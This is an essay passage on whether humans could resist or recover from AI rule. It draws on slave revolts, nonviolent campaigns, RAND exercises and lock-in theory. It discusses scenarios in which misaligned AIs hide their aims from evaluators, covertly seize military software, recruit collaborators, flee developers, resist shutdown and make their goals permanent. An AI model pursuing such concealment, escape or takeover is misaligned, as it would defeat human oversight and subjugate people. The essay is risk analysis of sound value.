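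The rebellion that began in northern Saint-Domingue in August 1791 succeeded against these odds. Tens of thousands of people joined it. The white colonists were already divided over the French Revolution and were fighting the colony's free people of colour. The rebels were poorly armed and soon lost the plain, but nobody could dislodge them from the mountains. France sent 12,000 soldiers in 1792, and tropical fevers quickly devastated them. When whites and free people of colour finally joined forces in 1793, the rebels seemed likely to lose. Then France went to war with Spain and England, and Spain recruited the rebels as soldiers. The French officials running Saint-Domingue abolished slavery in a desperate attempt to keep the colony.

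Disease would not stop an army of robots, and a single AI ruler would have no foreign enemies who could recruit its rebels. Even in the most successful case, the rebels' large numbers and the mountainous terrain were not enough to win the war.

Failed revolts can still help people who took no part in them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* summarises a study by the historian David Richardson, who found 392 shipboard revolts between about 1650 and 1860 in records of more than 27,000 voyages. As many as one ship in ten may have had a revolt in the eighteenth century. Few succeeded, and USA Today Network's *Shipboard revolt* reports that captives took over about 40 ships in 300 years. But traders took precautions against revolts, such as doubling their crews, which made each voyage more expensive. Richardson estimates that the trade would otherwise have carried about a million more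 people to the Americas.

Resistance could similarly make forced labour less attractive to an AI. The AI might respond by offering wages or using fewer human workers. It might also replace people with machines sooner, which slave traders could not do.

### Soldiers and officials who refuse orders

Unarmed movements have often defeated governments that had far more weapons, because soldiers and officials stopped obeying. The best-known evidence is Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, described in Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*.

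By 2020 the count had reached 628 mass campaigns to overthrow a national leadership or win territorial independence, 303 of them armed and 325 overwhelmingly nonviolent. Chenoweth reports these outcomes for the 565 campaigns that had ended:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Success in this sense is weak evidence that life improved afterwards. *Nonviolent resistance and its discontents*, an introduction to a special issue of the Journal of Peace Research, lists the complexity of revolutionary success among the problems that limit research in this field. The data also cover only mass campaigns, so they leave out movements that police crushed while they were small.

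Resistance campaigns have become less likely to succeed. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded as much as 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time from 2010 to 2019, when violent campaigns succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 per cent of a country's population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Recent movements also rely more on marches than on strikes, more often have a violent fringe, and do more of their organising online, where governments can watch them. Chenoweth finds less support for the idea that governments have become better at repression. An AI government might well be better at it, since it would be well suited to watching and infiltrating online groups.

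Large movements succeed mainly by winning over people the ruler relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and international sanctions. Every human ruler needs people like these, because someone has to fire the guns and collect the taxes.

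An automated police force or army would remove this route, because robots would have no relatives among the protesters and would not care what their neighbours thought. The people who repaired the robots could still refuse, but only until robots did the repairs as well. A demonstration would also lose much of its purpose if nobody on the other side could change their mind. The 51 per cent success rate is a poor guide to the chances of success against an AI, because those campaigns all faced rulers who depended on human help.

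Human governments might build the automated army themselves. Shulman describes how rival powers could rush to do so because they distrust one another and fear falling behind. If misaligned AIs had secretly gained control of the software, the takeover might consist of the army ignoring an order, and humans would then have no soldiers of their own to call on.

Patel objects that the Taliban and the Vietcong outlasted American forces that had far better technology. Shulman replies that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from easily suppressing violence among the population. An AI might not accept such limits. It could also watch individuals through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones, with enough cognitive labour to make sense of the recordings. He mentions a more extreme possibility from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*,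 in which everyone has to carry a device that can kill them. He concludes that no insurgency will work once an AI has this much control.

Nobody has tested this argument, which assumes a ruler that already dominates the world militarily. It is hard to fault under that assumption, but much weaker for an AI that is still short of robots or computing power.

### Allying with a rival AI

Enslaved people resisted most successfully when their masters had enemies. Genovese describes how France, Britain and Spain repeatedly stirred up revolt among the people their rivals had enslaved. In the 1730s, Spain invited enslaved people in South Carolina to live free in Florida because it wanted them to defend the border. Toussaint Louverture, who became leader of the revolution in Saint-Domingue, played Spain, France and England against one another while he built up his own army.

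People under AI rule could try this if the AIs had conflicting aims. The people would have to offer something that affected the outcome of the conflict, such as skilled work, local knowledge or control of a power station. The opportunity would disappear if the AIs reached an agreement, if one of them won, or if each could fight just as well without human help.

Even a successful alliance can turn out badly for the weaker ally. Spain kept slaves in its own colonies while it recruited the rebels of Saint-Domingue. France abolished slavery there when it needed the rebels, but Napoleon later sent an army to restore it. The former slaves could resist because they had weapons and experience of war. People who helped one AI defeat another would be safer if they came out of the war with a similar ability to resist, but a cautious AI would try to prevent that.

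A war between AIs would also be dangerous for bystanders. Shulman argues that the threat of mutual destruction may deter an AI less than it deters a human government, because an AI may not mind losing most of its copies if some survive with the means to rebuild. Rebuilding would require very advanced technology, since making chips currently depends on enormous supply chains.

### Human collaborators

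An AI could also recruit human allies. Shulman imagines a misaligned AI offering advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind in AI, in return for workers, factories or server farms. It could show good faith by providing some benefits that they could check at once. It could also promise to treat people well afterwards, threaten those who refused, and point out to each government that another might accept the offer.

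The AI needs only one government to agree. Patel doubts that any would be foolish enough, but if each of ten countries has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35 per cent. A government that expects another to accept may decide it is safer to be on the winning side. Resistance would then split into rival camps, with some people fighting for the AI.

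Shulman's example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards had better weapons but were so few that the Aztecs could have overwhelmed them. Groups that resented Aztec rule joined the Spaniards and supplied the vast majority of the forces that overthrew the empire. Spain then gradually subjugated its allies too. An AI might need even fewer allies than the Spaniards, because it could make each of them much more powerful. A small force can thus conquer a divided population, though the conquistadors still wanted local labour after they had won, and an AI might not.

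Collaborators can become some of a ruler's most determined defenders. After a revolt in Surinam in 1772, the Dutch freed about 300 enslaved men and sent them against the rebels. The freed men held the rebels back until troops arrived from Europe. Once they had chosen the Dutch side, they could not safely switch. The rebels sometimes spared white prisoners but executed every one of these men they caught, and the Dutch would have treated deserters as traitors.

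Historians and political scientists disagree about how a resistance movement should deal with collaborators. Genovese argued that collaboration will remain the sensible choice until it is as dangerous as rebellion, and that no slave revolt that hesitated to use terror had a chance. Chenoweth finds that movements with a violent fringe tend to do worse, because violence invites repression and makes it harder to win sympathy. The two may be describing different situations. Restraint helps when soldiers and bystanders might change sides, but slave rebels could expect little sympathy from an armed white population. Against an automated ruler, a movement would have fewer people to win over through restraint, but attacking collaborators would also do little good if the AI could protect or replace them.

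### How governments could respond

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has studied what governments could do while they still have armies and officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, beginning in spring 2025, in which 11 to 14 people played senior advisers to the US President. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest.

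The players first learned of a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and struck other countries. They did not know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading through the world's computer systems, but nobody knew the agents' goals.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for war if China was responsible but to cooperate with China quickly if a rogue AI was, and they could not do both. Many thought that existing capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to a widespread rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Before any crisis, they wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan. They also wanted to understand the AI's motives well enough to communicate with it. The exercises show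 what experienced people found missing, but not which responses would work, because the designers wrote the AI's behaviour into the story.

The RAND report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread across the world. It concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, that countries should plan together in advance, and that prevention matters most. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

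If a working government would struggle, people who had already lost their government would have much less chance. They could not command armed forces or coordinate openly with other countries. Some of the preparations might still help them. A town with its own backup power and communications would be harder for an AI to control through the systems the town depended on.

### The weak points of an AI ruler

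The bleakest arguments assume a single AI that is nearly all-powerful and makes no serious mistakes. A real AI ruler might be much weaker, especially at first.

The AI might depend on a small number of large data centres. Shulman points out that these are easy to identify and that people could destroy them until the AI had its own infrastructure or control over society. The AI could later spread to smaller machines, but a very large model needs many chips to run, and smaller versions would lose some of its abilities.

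The AI could also lack the computing power to watch everyone closely. If one running copy could follow 100 people at once (an invented figure), watching eight billion would take 80 million copies, and those copies could not design robots or manage factories at the same time. Simple software could do much of the watching, but an AI with limited computing power would still have to watch some people less closely, and they would have more chance to organise.

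*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, argues that an early misaligned AI might be unable to improve itself safely. Such an AI would face the same problem as its makers, because a more capable successor might not share its goals. In one scenario in the post, the AI decides that building a successor is too risky and flees its developers instead. People would then face an opponent of roughly human ability, at least until it learned how to control a successor.

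Conspiring would not be easy for AIs either. During training and testing they would have to keep producing work that satisfied human evaluators, including good plans for stopping an AI revolt. Shulman thinks this makes their task far harder than any human coup or revolution, although poor computer security and the AIs' intelligence would help them. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five.

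People might also protect enough of what they rely on to make coercion difficult. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an optimistic RAND paper about designing practical safeguards for American infrastructure, even against a superintelligence. The paper's outlook is more hopeful than Vermeer's conclusion but compatible with it, because protecting a system in advance is often easier than removing an intruder that has already spread.

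Most of these weaknesses would be greatest early on, when the AI still needed human workers and its data centres were exposed. A sensible AI would therefore avoid open conflict until later. Shulman expects an early takeover to involve secrecy for this reason, with people happily building the chips and robots because every report was reassuring. People would then see no reason to resist when they were most able to.

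## Whether subjugation would be permanent, and how it compares with lock-in

People who missed their best chance to resist an AI ruler might get another in fifty years, or never. Past regimes ended because their rulers died, lost wars or could no longer rely on their soldiers, and an AI might have none of these weaknesses. Researchers call the possibility of a permanent society *lock-in*, although many of them worry about human rulers at least as much as about AI.

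### How lock-in differs from subjugation

Lock-in is a state of affairs, good or bad, that becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Subjugation concerns who decides how people live, regardless of how long that lasts, so lock-in and subjugation can each occur without the other.

| | Very hard to change | Open to change |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems rule | An AI holds power and has closed every way for people to regain it | An AI rules for thirty years, then loses a war, and people take back control |
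| Humans rule | A dynasty uses obedient AI to stay in power for ever, or free countries sign an unbreakable peace and everyone lives well | Most of human history |

A society can also slide from human rule to something close to AI rule without any AI seizing power. Suppose voters in 2040 adopt a constitution they love and build an AI to enforce it permanently. In 2140 their great-grandchildren want to amend it, but the AI blocks the change and nobody alive can overrule it.

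Lock-in is hard to define exactly, as the philosopher William MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If it means that nobody can change a society, the definition leaves out rulers who could change it but never will, such as an AI that could free its subjects any day but never does. MacAskill prefers a definition from *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular moment if its long-run outcome was really uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, including a narrower one that Riedel gave in 2021, which requires a single AI decision-maker whose values never change.

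Under the 2022 definition, lock-in can come before subjugation. If governments handed their armies to an AI in 2035 and it took power in 2045, the lock-in might date from 2035. People could also live under AI rule for decades before anything settled whether it would last.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Both estimates are personal judgements, but they show why a researcher who studies lock-in may write little about AI rulers.

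### Unrecoverable dystopia

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by their permanent outcome. This could be a world without people, a world without civilisation, or an *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

Ord classifies dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, and an EA Forum entry gives examples. In an *enforced* dystopia, such as George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some actors want the dystopia and impose it on the rest. Nobody wants an *undesired* dystopia. In a thought experiment by Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and unite to kill anyone who breaks the rules. All the citizens hate this, but none can safely be the first to stop. In a *desired* dystopia, most people approve of a world that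 has lost nearly everything of value.

AI rule could create an enforced, undesired or desired dystopia. It would be enforced if an AI forced people to work. It could be undesired if several AIs would each prefer to treat people better but would lose ground to the others by doing so. It might be desired if its subjects had grown up unable to imagine another life.

Comfortable subjugation is harder to classify as a dystopia. Since a dystopia is a world that lacks most of the value it could have had, people with different moral theories will apply the word differently. Classical utilitarians might apply it even to a world in which everyone lived like the richest people today, if a far happier world had been possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) avoids part of this problem with the category of *permanent human disempowerment*, which applies when humanity loses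 both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to restore it, even if people remain numerous and prosperous. Permanent rule by a kind AI dictator would clearly qualify, whether or not the result was a dystopia. Applying the category still requires judging which kinds of influence matter.

### What ended totalitarian states

The economist Bryan Caplan has studied how partial precedents for Ord's enforced dystopia ended. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he summarised a book chapter on whether a totalitarian government could control the world and last. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the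 Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets.

Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be brief or whether the world had been lucky. He argued that the answer depends on succession, because a regime lasts if each generation of leaders is as committed as the one before. But as long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see abroad weakens their faith in the system. Caplan therefore feared any technology that solved the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government, which would leave no other countries to learn from or fall behind.

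A single AI that took over would need no successor and have no foreign rivals, which would make its rule more likely to last. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, lists war, failed succession and resistance as typical causes of collapse. A ruler with automated police would also have less to fear from resistance.

Caplan relies on three large cases, so the historical evidence is thin. North Korea, which the EA Forum entry calls an arguable example of a stable local dystopia, has passed power from father to son twice while sharing a border with a rich democracy. That suggests outside influence is weaker than he thought, at least where a government can keep most of it out. Two of his three regimes also softened, one long before it ended and the other without ending. Life in China was much better under Deng than under Mao, but citizens still could not vote the party out. An AI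 could likewise treat people better without giving them any power.

### How an AI ruler could prevent change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let a dominant power preserve its values indefinitely. MacAskill sets out their method for a human government that wants to make its constitution permanent:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
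2. Give it control of the armed and police machines, and have them stop anyone from building machines that are not loyal to the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. Now and then, reload the original and have it check whether later versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the United States Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. An AI ruler could use the same method to protect its own goals.

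Digital storage makes the third step much more reliable than any human tradition. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage between checks, and damage to one copy is independent of damage to the others. A ruler could keep three copies and, at each check, repair any copy that differs from the majority. This can fail only if at least two copies are damaged between checks, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three must be damaged, and the chance is about 1 in 100 million. Each extra pair of copies makes an error hundreds of times less likely.

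But copying a goal exactly does not determine how an AI will act on it as the world changes. An AGI from 2040 might badly misunderstand the society of 2540, and newer versions might be clever enough to fool it. The method also works only if someone can give an AGI a chosen goal. A misaligned AI might be unable to do that for its successors, so unless it refused to improve itself, its early rule could be much less stable than the method would make it.

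A regime whose ruler never dies does not have to manage a succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, that regime could last indefinitely. An AI ruler would not need this technology, because it can run for as long as it has working hardware. It might also be able to edit itself so that no evidence or argument would change its mind.

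Loyal machines would suppress any rebellion, but a sufficiently advanced ruler might never face one. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship with such advanced technology would probably design its population to approve of it, and would then have no reason to monitor them. Most of that population would be AI. Choosing the preferences of human children would take further advances in biology, so humans would probably remain capable of discontent longer than AIs.

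The method is most secure if there is only one ruler, but several could also divide the world permanently if defending territory became much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until someone invented a way round them. At *technological maturity*, when a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, no new weapon would appear to overcome such an advantage. Each AI could then hold its territory, and the people in it, for ever.

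Many people find lock-in hard to believe because human societies have never stopped changing. MacAskill replies by comparing civilisation to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison illustrates his claim but doesn't support it, since nobody knows whether civilisation has a state it would settle into. Holden Karnofsky, another prominent supporter of the idea, has named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his own argument for the importance of this century. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he calls his main treatment of it hand-wavy and not very thorough. He had claimed that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, which is a much stronger claim than that it could keep one stable for a few centuries.

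### The arithmetic of permanence

Whether AI rule lasts for ever depends less on people's chance of ending it in the early years than on how fast that chance falls. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance of regaining control each year. Their subjugation then has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century and a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. If the yearly chance stays constant, however small it is, AI rule eventually ends.

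The yearly chance that subjugation ends might instead start at about 1 per cent and halve every century as the ruler becomes more secure. The yearly chances would then add up to about 1 over the first century, a half over the second and a quarter over the third, and their total would never exceed about 2. When yearly chances are small, the probability that subjugation never ends is roughly e to the power of minus their total. Here that is e⁻², or about 13 per cent.

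The share of cases in which subjugation never ends depends heavily on how fast the yearly chance of it ending declines. If that chance halves every fifty years, the yearly chances add up to about 1, and 37 per cent of cases never end. The share is 82 per cent if the chance halves every ten years and 2 per cent if it takes two centuries to halve.

Subjugation would not be permanent if the yearly chance of liberation fell towards zero too slowly. Suppose the chance of liberation in year *t*, if it has not already happened, is 1/(100 + *t*). This chance starts at about 1 per cent and falls towards zero, but the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit, so the probability that subjugation lasts for ever is zero.

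| Chance that AI rule lasts | Constant 1% a year | Starts at 1%, halves every century | 1 in (100 + *t*) in year *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 500 years | 0.7% | 14% | 17% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 13% | 9% |
| 10,000 years | Practically zero | 13% | 1% |
| For ever | Zero | 13% | Zero |

MacAskill describes how a ruler might bring about such a decline. A world government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The idea is plausible, but doubling the period is not enough by itself. A ruler with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, which take 10,230 years, and a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty, which take about ten million. The probability of survival still approaches zero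 as the number of periods grows. For rule to be permanent, the risk in each period has to shrink as well. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the ruler has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

Writing for Econlib in 2008, Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand at 5 per cent, which he called guesswork. Even if such a government were certain to emerge, its yearly chance of ending would have to average less than 0.3 per cent for it to have a 5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. He evidently expects a world regime to be much more durable than the ones he studied.

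The subjects could judge how likely their subjugation was to be permanent partly from how long it had lasted. Suppose they initially thought it equally likely that the yearly chance of liberation would stay at 1 per cent or would start there and halve every century. They would put the probability of permanent subjugation at 7 per cent. After 500 years without liberation, they should raise it to 90 per cent, because they would almost certainly have been freed by then if the chance had stayed at 1 per cent.

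This inference depends on the two possibilities they started with. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by some date does not establish that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who claims permanence must also explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. They apply the same standard to predictions. Most arguments for permanent AI rule satisfy it only in part, because they cover how an AI might close each route but not how fast.

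### What could end AI rule

Subjugation would be permanent only if every route to liberation closed. Suppose the 1 per cent chance of liberation each year comes from four independent routes, each with a 0.25 per cent chance: a war between AIs, a change in the ruler's goals, a disaster, and a decision by the ruler to hand back control. If the AI eliminates three of them and the fourth stays as it was, its rule has an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

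However, people may not be freed when an AI ruler falls, because another AI may replace it. Suppose a ruler has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, and another AI takes over nine times out of ten. People then have a 0.1 per cent chance of being freed each year, so their subjugation has a 90 per cent chance of lasting at least a century and a 61 per cent chance of lasting at least 500 years.

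**Conflict between AIs** is the closest parallel to the foreign wars that ended regimes like Hitler's, but binding treaties could make it rare. MacAskill suggests that two countries could each build armed machines loyal to a treaty and verify that loyalty by reading the goals in each other's AI. Nobody can yet read an AI's goals well enough to do this. If rival AIs learned how, they could permanently avoid the losses of war, and people could no longer benefit from wars between them.

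**An AI's goals could change** through learning, through errors that the checks missed, or through the selection among copies that Lo and Zhao model, which could continue for centuries after a takeover. But change can be for the worse, and people who live because an AI cares slightly about them have more to lose from a shift in its goals than forced labourers do.

Disasters that disable machines, such as a software flaw that every copy shares, could end AI rule without anyone intending it. MacAskill expects better forecasting and technology to make such events rare. They would free only those people who could live without the machines.

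AI rule would end least violently if the AI decided to restore human control. MacAskill grants that even a world dictator might later give up power or reconsider what is worth wanting. He explains that most would not, because power helps protect whatever a ruler values, and a ruler who has secured another ten years has no obvious reason to stop there. An AI with a limited aim, such as preventing a nuclear war, would have less reason to stay in charge, but it might never consider the danger over.

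Unlike the other routes, this one could become more likely with time. An AI that ruled people because it feared a rival would have less to fear once it had spread across many star systems. It could then let people govern the Earth at almost no risk to itself. They would still depend on its goodwill, since it could take the planet back at any time.

Even if subjugation ended, much could remain locked in. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to every reachable galaxy. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. If people regained control of the Earth after two centuries, AI systems might already own everything beyond it.

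### Whether people could take control back in practice

Before a takeover, the best sign of how long a loss of control would last is how easily people could take back what they have already handed over to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki trace how safeguards against AI could fail and ask whether delegation remains reversible in practice. A legal right to cancel it is not enough. A city might have the right to stop using the AI that runs its water supply but be unable to, because the engineers who knew the pumps have retired.

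Their account of what intervention requires can serve as a test for any task that people have given to AI:

- **Observation.** Can anyone see what the system is doing that matters?
- **Location.** If something goes wrong, can they find every component that is involved?
- **Authority.** Does someone have the right to stop it, and the time and information to make that decision?
- **Isolation.** Can they disconnect those components without the rest carrying on?
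- **Dependence.** How much harm would people suffer while the system was off?
- **Fallback.** Is there another way to do the job that would not fail for the same reason?

The water supply passes the question on authority but fails the questions on dependence and fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki give no method for turning the answers into a score, and failing one question can be enough to prevent people from taking a task back.

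They also separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A city that lets AI control all its traffic lights has little say over any particular light, but it could go back to timers tomorrow. An army whose officers approve every AI recommendation seems to have more control, but if the officers no longer know how to plan without the AI, the army is much closer to losing that control permanently.

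The most convincing way to apply the test would be to switch a system off for a week and watch what happens. Success would show only that people could manage the system's task without it for that long under those conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that results from a limited range of conditions cannot prove that an arrangement will stay safe. An AI that tolerates a drill might still resist a shutdown that threatens its existence.

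After a takeover, people would fail the test on authority, whatever the other answers were. Having a fallback would still matter, because it would determine whether people had a chance to recover or starved if the AIs fought each other or the machines failed. A ruler that wanted to stay in power permanently would therefore have reason to take away people's farms, tools and technical manuals, even if they showed no sign of rebelling.

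### Policies against subjugation, lock-in or both

Some measures would reduce the risks of both subjugation by AI and lock-in by humans, while others would reduce one risk but leave the other unchanged or increase it.

| Measure | Effect on subjugation by AI | Effect on lock-in by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend | Removes a main cause | None, or makes it easier |
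| Keeping skills and backup systems that work without AI | Makes it easier to withdraw in time | Makes citizens harder to control |
| Keeping armed machines under several independent authorities | Makes a takeover harder | Makes a dictatorship harder |
| A world government or a single international AI project | Could slow a dangerous race | Removes outside rivals |
| Expiry dates on laws and treaties that AI enforces | Small | Limits it directly |
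| Fair rules for sharing out star systems | None | Stops the first arrivals from keeping everything |

The difference is clearest in alignment research, because an obedient AI is also what a dictator would need to follow MacAskill's four steps. Alignment work protects people from lock-in only if someone also limits what an AI's owners can order it to do.

Governments might need to cooperate internationally to stop a race towards unsafe AI, but Caplan warned that uniting the world against a catastrophe could create a worse one. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists essays from January 2026 on an international project to develop AGI, on world government and on a global convention to govern a rapid rise in AI capability, so researchers now treat the question as a practical one. Sienicki and Sienicki favour shared testing methods, technical standards and incident reports, but do not think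 every country needs the same rules. Such cooperation would leave countries independent of one another, as Caplan wanted, but it might be too weak to restrain a government that expected to win the race.

Measures that keep delegation reversible are the strongest candidates for reducing both risks, because people can adopt them without knowing whether the future ruler would be a person or a machine. They are also burdensome in ordinary times. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill accepts that the case for trying to improve the long-run future depends on finding convincing ways to do so, and he offers his own list only as potential actions.

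Comparing such measures by the share of catastrophes that people recover from can mislead. In an invented example based on a warning from Sienicki and Sienicki, 10 out of 100 possible futures contain an AI catastrophe, and people recover in six of those 10. A new policy prevents five of the six recoverable catastrophes and one of the four permanent ones. The policy reduces the number of futures that end in permanent loss from four to three, but it looks harmful when judged by the recovery rate, which falls from 60% to 25%.

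## How bad life under AI rule would be

People who could never overrule an AI might still be healthy, rich and fond of it. Whether they would have lost anything that matters is more a moral question than a predictive one, and philosophers can disagree about it even when they imagine the same lives.

### Kind masters

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that with luck the machines might keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even being kept as pets would be slavery.

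He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which being left alone is not enough. A free person must also be safe from anyone who could interfere at will. In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it:

1. has the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if whoever interferes can ignore the interests and opinions of the people affected. A tax inspector's interference is not arbitrary, because he takes people's money under laws that citizens can challenge and change. A slave owner who never gives an order still dominates his slaves, because he could give one at any time.

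Sparrow argues that people would not be free even under a friendly AI that interfered only for their own good. Like people under a benevolent dictator, they could do as they liked only while their ruler allowed it. For people to be free, their rulers must justify decisions to them, and the people must be able to stop the rulers if the justification fails. In a democracy, the final check is that citizens can overthrow the government. An AI that consulted people before every decision would meet the first requirement but not the second, because a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to limit its power.

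Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if engineers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if its design made such a desire impossible, and he doubts that anyone could impose this on a superintelligence. Trying would also be risky, because an AI with a permanently fixed idea of what is good for people could not correct a mistake in that idea.

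Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects humans to fail this test even under a kind AI. They would try to please the AI, as dogs try to please their owners, and would struggle to make plans while wondering how it might react. This prediction could be wrong, because if the AI had not abused its power for three centuries, people might worry about it no more than they worry about the Moon, though it would still dominate them by Pettit's definition.

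### Parents, states and neighbours

Sparrow's argument that living at another's mercy is slavery may also condemn ordinary parenthood, since young children cannot challenge their parents' power. But the law limits what parents may do, teachers and relatives can report abuse, and children grow up. The argument does condemn the legal power of life and death that Roman fathers held over their children, even adult ones, which few people today would defend. An AI ruler would be more like a Roman father than a modern parent, unless it was raising people to be its equals.

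Pettit's definition is harder to apply to states, because no single citizen can overthrow a government and a small minority can lose every vote. The definition allows for degrees of domination, so someone with a vote and access to independent courts is less dominated than the subject of an absolute king. But if everyone is dominated to some degree, calling humans under AI rule slaves is not enough. It also matters how much more dominated they would be than people are now, and what they would get in return.

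Sparrow's answer to the case of an AI guaranteed to be kind has a similar difficulty. In a town of 10,000 people, any 9,999 could rob the remaining one if they all wanted to, yet nobody would call the residents slaves. A republican can reply that the neighbours are not a single agent, since they would first have to agree on the robbery, and some would refuse or warn the victim. This reply works for the town, but it does not apply to people ruled by one AI whose copies all act together.

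A more serious problem is that human governments may not remain accountable either. In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that once machines have replaced workers and soldiers, whoever commands the machines could seize power. Requiring several officials to approve every order would not solve this, since they could seize power together. Alexander proposes instead making military AI loyal to democracy itself, and he accepts that this is already a partial handover to AI.

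The citizens of such a country could not overthrow its army, so by Sparrow's standard they would be dominated. But they would also be dominated if the robot soldiers obeyed a president. Sparrow can avoid both outcomes because he concludes that people should reconsider doing AI research at all, but his argument gives less guidance to anyone who has to choose between human and machine masters.

### Losing first place peacefully

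Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks people who worry about AI risk are wrong to treat all human disempowerment as a catastrophe. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from the peaceful kind, in which humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, perhaps to a very low level, while individual people live as well as before or better. A future in which AIs took everyone's property, removed all human rights or overheated the planet would not count as peaceful.

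His model is the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Within a century or two, aristocrats went from dominating society to having a minor role in it. Many still prospered, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense and they could invest in industry themselves.

Barnett also argues on moral grounds that if an AI had the kind of mind that entitles a human to freedom, there would be no good reason to deny it freedom merely because it is not biological. Parents accept that their children will grow up, become free and perhaps become powerful. He imagines parents who design a genetically engineered child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its wishes if it would rather collect paperclips. Most people would find this horrifying, but Barnett thinks it closely resembles how many researchers talk about aligning AI. He accepts that people should extend freedoms to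 AIs cautiously, since they have far more experience of how children turn out than of how AIs do.

Sparrow's and Barnett's views are closer than they first appear. Sparrow sees a deep tension between AI freedom and human freedom. If an AI has interests of its own, a company that can delete or retrain it at will meets Pettit's conditions for dominating it. The republican argument would then count against humans ruling AI as well as AI ruling humans. Nobody knows whether AI systems have, or will have, such interests.

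Barnett's definition of "peaceful" already includes good behaviour by the AIs in the future, which is the weak point in his case. He argues that AIs with legal freedoms would have reason to pursue their goals within the law instead of fighting. That may be true while humans are strong enough to make fighting dangerous. Later, humans could no longer enforce their own rights and would have to rely on AIs to uphold them.

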